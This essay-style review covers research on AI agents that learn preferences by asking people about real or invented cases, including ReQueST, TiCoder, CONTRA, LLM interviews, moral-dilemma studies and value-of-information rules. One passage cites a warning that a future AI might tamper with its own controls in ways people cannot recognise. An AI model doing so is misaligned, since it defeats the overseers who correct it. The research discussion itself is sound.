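*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to collect three apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena, seen from its own viewpoint. In one version the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge. The team had twenty contractors each spend eight hours exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe, then used the recordings to train a model that could generate video of what the agent would see.

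One contractor then spent eight hours judging 500 generated clips of random behaviour. The program used these judgements to make 200 more clips, half with the highest reward it could find and half with the lowest, and one contractor judged those in two hours. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent came too close to the edge.

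| Method | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900 |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer, all by contractors |

The falls under ReQueST happened while contractors were exploring the arena to collect video. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, and they think more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. When they removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the model of the environment and collected new judgements, the final agent was about as safe as before. Clips in which the agent only came near the edge were enough for it to learn to avoid falling.

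The method depends on visible signs that danger is approaching. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip, so there may be no "nearly dropped" clip to judge. People must also recognise the danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues warn that a future AI system might tamper with its own controls in ways that people can't recognise, in which case labellers couldn't give a useful answer even if the clip were perfectly sharp.

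The clips in this experiment were blurry. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues report that the blur harmed both the quality of the feedback and the agent's performance. The problem of unrecognisable queries had recurred, even though the system's inventors had tried to keep the queries realistic.

The instructions told contractors to draw a 0 if a clip was too blurry to judge or if no apple was in view, so the reward model received the same number whether a contractor couldn't judge the clip or saw nothing in it that mattered. Marking unreadable frames separately would have made it possible to leave them out of training and to measure how often the invented questions failed.

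Only one contractor at a time judged the clips, so the experiment can't show how well people agree about them. Its comparisons also don't isolate the effect of choosing the clips well, because the standard learner differed from ReQueST in every respect. The results show that people can train a fairly competent agent by judging imagined behaviour, but not how much the 200 specially designed clips contributed. Better video generators should remove much of the blur, but they could also make wrong predictions look convincing. A person who judged such a clip correctly would still be teaching the agent about something that would never happen.

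### Extensions in 2026

Some preferences matter only in certain surroundings. A robot can't learn whether someone prefers a muddy shortcut to a longer dry path if its simulated world contains no mud. In *CRED* (2026), the program therefore designs the environment as well as the two movements that the person compares.

To calculate information gain, a program has to sample many reward functions that fit the answers so far. This is easy when the reward function has only a few weights but hard when it is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method that makes this sampling practical for neural networks.

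Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied robots that have already been given some demonstrations. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may be careful about her laptop but give little thought to how close the mug comes to her. The demonstrations then wrongly suggest that she doesn't mind the mug being close. A standard program would start from this error and waste its early questions correcting it.

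Merker and colleagues use an existing technique to detect which features the teacher neglected, and a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task. Their program keeps what it has learned about the laptop, discards what it has learned about the distance to the person and treats an apple on the table as irrelevant. Almost all its remaining uncertainty is then about the distance to the person, so choosing questions by information gain favours pairs of movements that differ in that distance. In simulations with few questions, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%.

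The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks her to focus on them. In a user study, both the corrected starting point and the explanation significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. The explanation changes what the person pays attention to, rather than making the question easier or the picture clearer.

It works only if she can follow the instruction. Suppose one movement keeps the mug one unit further from her than the other but brings it three units closer to the laptop, and she cares equally about both distances. If she considers only her own distance from the mug, the choice model gives her a 73% chance of choosing that movement. If she can't help thinking about the laptop, the chance is 12%. She would then probably choose the other movement, and because the program assumes she ignored the laptop, it would infer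 that she likes hot coffee close by. Pairs that differ only in the feature she is told to consider would avoid this risk, but once the program assumes that she ignores everything else, its formula doesn't favour them.

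## Language-model agents that invent edge cases, 2023 to 2026

A robot's questions are limited to behaviour it can perform or simulate, but a language model can describe almost any case in words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences and then predict their decisions from the transcript, an approach they called generative active task elicitation. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the experiment is now useful mainly for its comparison of different kinds of question.

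### Five minutes of questions about bread, articles and email addresses

The interviews covered three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, which strings of text look like valid email addresses, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Each participant answered questions on one subject for five minutes and then judged a set of test cases. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if they said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much the score improved with each minute of the interview, so a method that improved the predictions early did better than one that improved them by the same amount late.

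GPT-4 generated one of three kinds of question for each participant. The first was about an invented case, such as whether to accept the address "user.name+alias@example.co.uk". The second was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness. The third was an open question, such as what hobbies the person has and why they are appealing. Only the first kind is a membership query, and the other two are closer to the robot Simon's feature queries.

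Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of being interviewed. For the articles, two further groups labelled real headlines that the program picked, either at random or for variety, from a collection of 160,000. The study had 388 participants, with about 30 for each method on articles and bread and about 20 on email.

| Subject | Compared with asking nothing | Compared with other methods |
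|---|---|---|
| Articles | Questions significantly better | Significantly better than labelling real headlines, especially with open questions |
| Stealing bread | Questions significantly better | Yes-or-no questions beat people's own descriptions, but not significantly |
| Email addresses | Only invented cases significantly better | Yes-or-no questions beat people's own descriptions, which were slightly worse than nothing |

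No kind of question did best in every subject. Open questions suit a subject like reading tastes, where one answer about hobbies applies to many articles. An email format consists of small rules about dots, plus signs and endings, and a concrete address easily brings up one of them. The email groups were too small to show that invented cases were better than the other two kinds of question.

People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. They also reported that questions about bread and email raised more points they had not considered than questions about articles did.

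This last finding is the best argument for inventing cases, because people are poor at listing their own exceptions. Those who described their reading tastes rated their description's coverage at 5.3 out of 7, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", a gap that a single invented address could have exposed.

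Li and colleagues describe their prompt as asking for an edge case that is informative but easy to answer. But in the prompt they print for invented cases, they ask only for the most informative one. Their request for short, understandable questions appears in the prompt for the other two kinds of question. With both prompts, GPT-4 wrote what seemed informative, without calculating anything like the information gain that Bıyık and colleagues used to choose questions for a robot.

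The participants could reply in their own words, which offset some of the difficulty. GPT-4 asked one of them whether a jobless person could steal bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant replied that this would be fine, but that stealing to get back at the corporation would not. Another accepted an address but added that part of it was "a bit weird". A yes-or-no button would not have recorded either remark, much as Simon never learned that one person's "yes" applied only to a full box of cereal.

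### Inputs that tell two programs apart

Coding assistants can also invent cases, in which the instance is an input to a program and the label is the output the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. One candidate program accepts "aa_bb_cc", and another rejects it because it contains three words. Programmers call an input like this, for which two candidates give different outputs, a distinguishing input. If the user says which output she wants, the assistant can discard the other program.

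The idea comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or formal descriptions. Older systems computed distinguishing inputs with logical solvers, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, consider out of the question for a general-purpose language like Python. Their system, TiCoder, has a language model write a number of candidate programs and a number of tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. It then runs every test on every candidate and scores the test by

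min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

If five of ten candidate programs pass a test and five fail it, the score is 1. If nine pass and one fails, the score is 1/9. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, so the method works much like query by committee, with the programs as the committee. The user can answer that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the output is undefined, as it would be for the square root of −4 in a program that handles only real numbers. TiCoder then removes the candidates that contradict the answer, or removes none if the answer is "undefined".

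This search has an advantage over the one Lang and Baum ran on digits. It looks for inputs on the boundary between candidate programs, and these can be short and easy to read, such as "aa_bb_cc". The user may not have considered three-word inputs before, but she can decide what her program should do with them. Her main difficulty is working out the right output when her own description already determines it.

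Fifteen programmers tried the method on three short tasks, each using a different version of the assistant for each task. They had to find the correct program among five candidates or say that there was none. The first version showed all five candidates without any tests. The second showed two tests before showing candidates and asked whether each test should pass. The third showed the same inputs but hid the proposed outputs, so the programmers had to supply them.

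| | No tests | Judge a proposed output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant. The other improvement in accuracy and the differences in time were not. At least in this small study, the extra questions did not slow the programmers down overall, probably because they then had fewer programs to check.

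One task given to experienced programmers was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. The input 1, 2, 4, 6 is clear, and the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but when the assistant hid the proposal, half of the programmers answered 3, probably because they looked for a gap between the numbers and forgot the start.

A proposed output might help people think, or they might just agree with it. The study can't show which, because nobody saw a wrong proposal for that list. On another task, both proposals were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them. But one of them was that "Hello_world" is all lowercase, and a capital letter is easier to notice than a missing zero.

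If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder removes every candidate that contradicts the answer, including all the correct ones, much as a wrong answer to the first question of a halving search would. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on standard programming problems, using the correct program as a simulated oracle. On one collection, a version of GPT-4 got its first suggestion right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one answer and 84% after five, so most of the benefit came from the first question. They acknowledge that these results are an upper limit on what the method could achieve with people, because the simulated oracle always answers correctly.

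### Choosing which questions to ask

Current coding agents can write long lists of questions, so researchers have turned to choosing among them. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict test of whether an answer would matter. Given a question, such as whether a search should ignore capital letters, a language model writes two plausible answers. It then writes three programs for each answer and at least seven inputs, and the method runs all six programs on every input. It keeps the question if at least two of the three programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two of the three for the other agree on a different output. Requiring a majority guards against differences caused by a bug in a single program.

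Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and 80 with complete ones. The benchmark lists the important questions for each incomplete task. With GPT-5.5, 59% of the questions from an agent that decided for itself when to ask were on the list, but it asked only 15% of the listed questions. With their method, the figures were 50% and 37%. Averaged over four models, the method's figures were 45% and 38%, so the agents still missed most of the important questions. A sensible question that the benchmark's makers had not thought of would also count as unnecessary.

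The test shows whether an answer would change what the program does on some input, but not how often anyone would use that input. A question passes if the answer makes a difference on just one input, and the language model made up the inputs. A question about how to sort names that consist only of punctuation could pass even if no such name ever turned up.

The user may also be unable to answer a question that matters a great deal. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed some of the information from software fault reports and let an agent ask questions before trying to repair the fault. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. A typical answerable question is "Which Python version?" The person who reported the fault is unlikely to know the answer to "What is the middleware execution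 order?", which concerns the software's inner workings.

By this measure, only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable, and the share fell as the number of questions rose. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, rewarding it for questions that were answerable, relevant, varied and not already answered in the report.

| Questions from | Number per fault | Answerable | Faults repaired |
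|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| Small trained model | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| The same without the reward for answerability | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

The small model did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Their repairs differed by only three of the 250 test cases, so the main gain is the smaller number of questions. In one case where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, the small model produced no questions.

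Without the reward for answerability, nearly all the benefit disappeared. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, repaired 29.6% of the faults when 34% of its questions were answerable, so something else about the questions must have changed too. The measure of answerability is also only a stand-in for what people know, because a user may know things she left out of her report or have forgotten things she put in.

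In this study, another language model played the user and answered from the full report. *Lost in Simulation*, a January 2026 study in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carried out tasks with an agent, calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" for human ones. Li and colleagues had found a similar limit earlier. When they gave GPT-4 invented personalities to play, its answers reproduced the human results fairly well for articles and email addresses but not for stealing bread. Simulated users are therefore least trustworthy on moral questions, where a designer might most want to avoid troubling real people.

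### How questions affect the person who answers them

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people check an assistant's work less carefully after it has asked them questions. Designers usually measure a question's burden by the time it takes to answer, which leaves out this effect. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations in turn, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one lock would take two weeks to arrive, although the person needed it within one.

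| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of the increase in acceptance was justified, because people who had answered questions got recommendations that followed their preferences, while the others got a random choice between the options and had more to object to. But those who had answered questions named the broken requirement in only 23% of cases when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it concerned another topic. Someone who has just told the assistant that she will install the lock herself, and gets a recommendation that respects this, seems less likely to notice that the lock will arrive too late.

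An agent that asks many questions may therefore learn more about what its user wants, while the user supervises it less. The questions in this experiment were realistic and easy, so the effect doesn't depend on confusing people. A smooth exchange may even strengthen it, since participants who had answered questions also felt better understood.

### Far-fetched cases in fluent prose

Lang and Baum's subject could see when an image was a tangle, but a user reading a far-fetched case in fluent prose has no such sign that something is wrong. An agent might ask, "If a neighbour's parrot had learned your bank password, would you want me to change it before telling you?" The user can understand the question and picture the situation, and she may well say yes without having any view about it. The agent then stores a "yes" that looks the same as her considered answer to a question about a real login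 from abroad.

The nearest precedent is the polls in which people gave opinions on laws that did not exist. The pollsters included those questions as deliberate traps, so they knew which answers to distrust. An agent that invents its own cases has no list of which answers to distrust.

A better generator removes the tangles from images like the digits, but better prose makes a far-fetched case like the parrot easier to answer without making the answer more meaningful. Borderline cases are still hard when they are described in words, but the person can at least explain what her answer depends on, as Li and colleagues' participant did about the bread.

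Moral psychologists have the most experience with far-fetched cases in clear language. Many use trolley problems, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Earlier research had found that people judge the same act differently depending on the role of the person who performs it. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved the problem to a more familiar setting, and the effect reversed. A program learning how a person's role affects moral judgments would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two versions.

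People treat far-fetched cases somewhat differently. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* compares trolley problems with dilemmas based on historical events. Its participants spent longer reading and deciding on the historical dilemmas and were better able to take them seriously. An agent could in principle treat a quick reply as a warning that the person didn't think about the case. But Koriat and Sorka found that people are also quick when they are confident, so a fast "yes" might instead mean that the case is obvious.

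A more direct method is to ask people whether a scenario is realistic. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 30 people, 26 of whom had used language-model agents, judged an agent's behaviour in invented scenarios and also said whether they thought the scenarios were feasible. The second question takes little extra time. An agent could also ask "Could this happen to you?" and, if the person says no, give their first answer less weight.

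### Do people do what they say they would do?

Even when a case is realistic, people may give an answer they would not act on. This matters to agent designers, who already use hypothetical cases to find out what people will permit. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a language model wrote requests that someone might make to an agent, covering 21 tools in eight areas of life. Participants then said which of their data the agent could use. They had no experience of many of these situations, and no real data were at stake.

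In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) presented 192 students with a real-life moral dilemma. Each student faced two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal electric shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

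The students who only read about the mice were twice as likely to say they would leave the button alone as the others were to actually leave it alone. The 192 had also judged ten hypothetical trolley problems a week or two earlier, and Bostyn and colleagues found that those judgements did not predict who would press the button. But according to the British Psychological Society, students who had favoured the greater good in the hypothetical problems tended to press the button faster and with less doubt.

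Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data and found the evidence weaker than it looked. For each trolley problem, the students had separately rated sacrificing one person and refusing to sacrifice anyone. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to get each student's overall preference. This preference was related to the student's real choice in the expected direction, but the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.077). They calculated that the data favoured neither the view that hypothetical answers predict behaviour nor the view that they don't.

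The experiment also never had the same student answer the hypothetical question about the mice and then face the real ones. It tested whether judgements about killing people predicted a decision about hurting mice, so it provides little evidence of how well a person's answer about one case predicts their behaviour in that same case. An agent's questions usually call for this narrower kind of prediction.

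The gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do does not always run in the same direction. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) point to their earlier experiment, in which the harm was a real loss of meals and the difference went the other way. An agent therefore could not correct for the gap by assuming that people are always bolder in real situations than in hypothetical ones.

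*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* replaced the mice with people and used a sample about four times as large as the first study's. Its 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. Answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" what they did, which suggests that such answers are a better guide to behaviour than the first study seemed to show.

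Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third chose differently the second time. Most of those who switched did so to spread the harm fairly, since one person or pair had already had a shock. Their values need not have changed, because the earlier shock made the second case different from the first. An agent that had recorded their first choice as a fixed rule would have got the second one wrong. Invented cases usually leave out this kind of history.

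*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports simulations of two kinds of inconsistency. In the first, people waver mainly when two options are nearly equal, and carefully chosen questions still give the program more information than random ones. In the second, the preferences themselves shift from one answer to the next. Carefully chosen questions then help only if the shifts are small, and can be less efficient than random ones if the shifts are large. A likely reason is that the program bases each question on earlier answers, so it keeps refining its estimate of preferences the person no longer has.

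### What a question is worth

An agent that can ask anything needs a way to weigh the likely benefit of an answer against the burden of getting it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) borrow a standard rule from decision theory. The agent estimates how well it would do if it acted now and how well it would do, on average, after hearing the answer. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden of asking.

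A language model supplies the probabilities, and the designer sets the cost. Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The rule also accounts for the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in a game about animals, so the agent had reason to ask more questions before making a diagnosis.

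For an invented case, the rule also has to allow for the possibility that the case never occurs. A simple version is

value = chance that the case arises × loss avoided × chance that the answer changes the action − cost of asking

Suppose an agent will tidy a woman's files for the next year and delete whatever it judges to be clutter. It can ask her about a real file or about a made-up case. Each question takes a minute of her time, and losses in the table are also in minutes of her work. All the figures are illustrative.

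| Question | Chance that it arises | Loss avoided | Chance that the answer changes the action | Value after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: may I delete the older of these two budgets? | 100% | 30 | 10% | +2 |
| Plausible: may I delete signed contracts that are over ten years old? | 20% | 300 | 25% | +14 |
| Rare: may I delete a file of random characters if it might be the only key to an encrypted backup? | 0.2% | 10,000 | 30% | +5 |
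| Far-fetched: may I delete a recipe collection if your only will is hidden in it, typed backwards? | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 50% | −1 |

In the first row, the agent would delete the older budget, and there is a 10% chance that she wants to keep it. Acting without an answer therefore loses her three minutes on average, and asking takes one. The rare question is worth more than this one, even though its case has only a one in 500 chance of occurring, because the loss would be about 170 hours of work. With that loss and a 30% chance of changing the action, asking would be worthwhile as long as the case had more than a one in 3,000 chance of occurring. The argument for asking about rare dangers, which applied to cars leaving the road, also applies to files.

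Losing the hidden will would be just as serious, but it is so unlikely that the expected benefit of asking about it is about a third of a second. The severity of a loss doesn't justify a question, even when combined with its rarity. If the agent already keeps every file it can't read, her answer about the key won't change anything, so the value of that question also falls to −1.

The probabilities in the first column are the weak point, because Dong and colleagues' agent gets them from a language model. A model that can describe a hidden will convincingly may also overestimate the chance of finding one. If it estimated that chance at one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the far-fetched question would appear to be worth four minutes. Counts from real data, such as how many people's folders contain old contracts or encryption keys, would be a safer basis where they exist.

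The agent also need not ask in advance if it would recognise an old contract and could stop to ask about it then. Asking in advance always takes a minute, while waiting takes 12 seconds on average, because a contract turns up in only 20% of cases. Asking in advance is worthwhile mainly if she will be out of reach while the agent works, or if the agent would not notice that the case had arisen. The key is an example of the second situation, because a file of random characters looks like rubbish. Her answer would tell the agent to set such files aside.

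Finally, the formula assumes that her answer matches what she would want if the case were real. Suppose the agent sorts receipts into two folders and already chooses the right one 90% of the time. If her answers about imaginary receipts match her later wishes only 85% of the time, an agent that follows them will make more mistakes than one that never asks, even if answering takes her no time or effort.

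The question about the key can still be worth asking despite such errors, because its two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If she wrongly says "keep it", a useless file takes up a little space, while wrongly saying "delete it" leaves her no worse off than if the agent had not asked, since it would have deleted the file anyway. Even if her answers are right only 70% of the time, the question is worth about three minutes after subtracting the time it takes.
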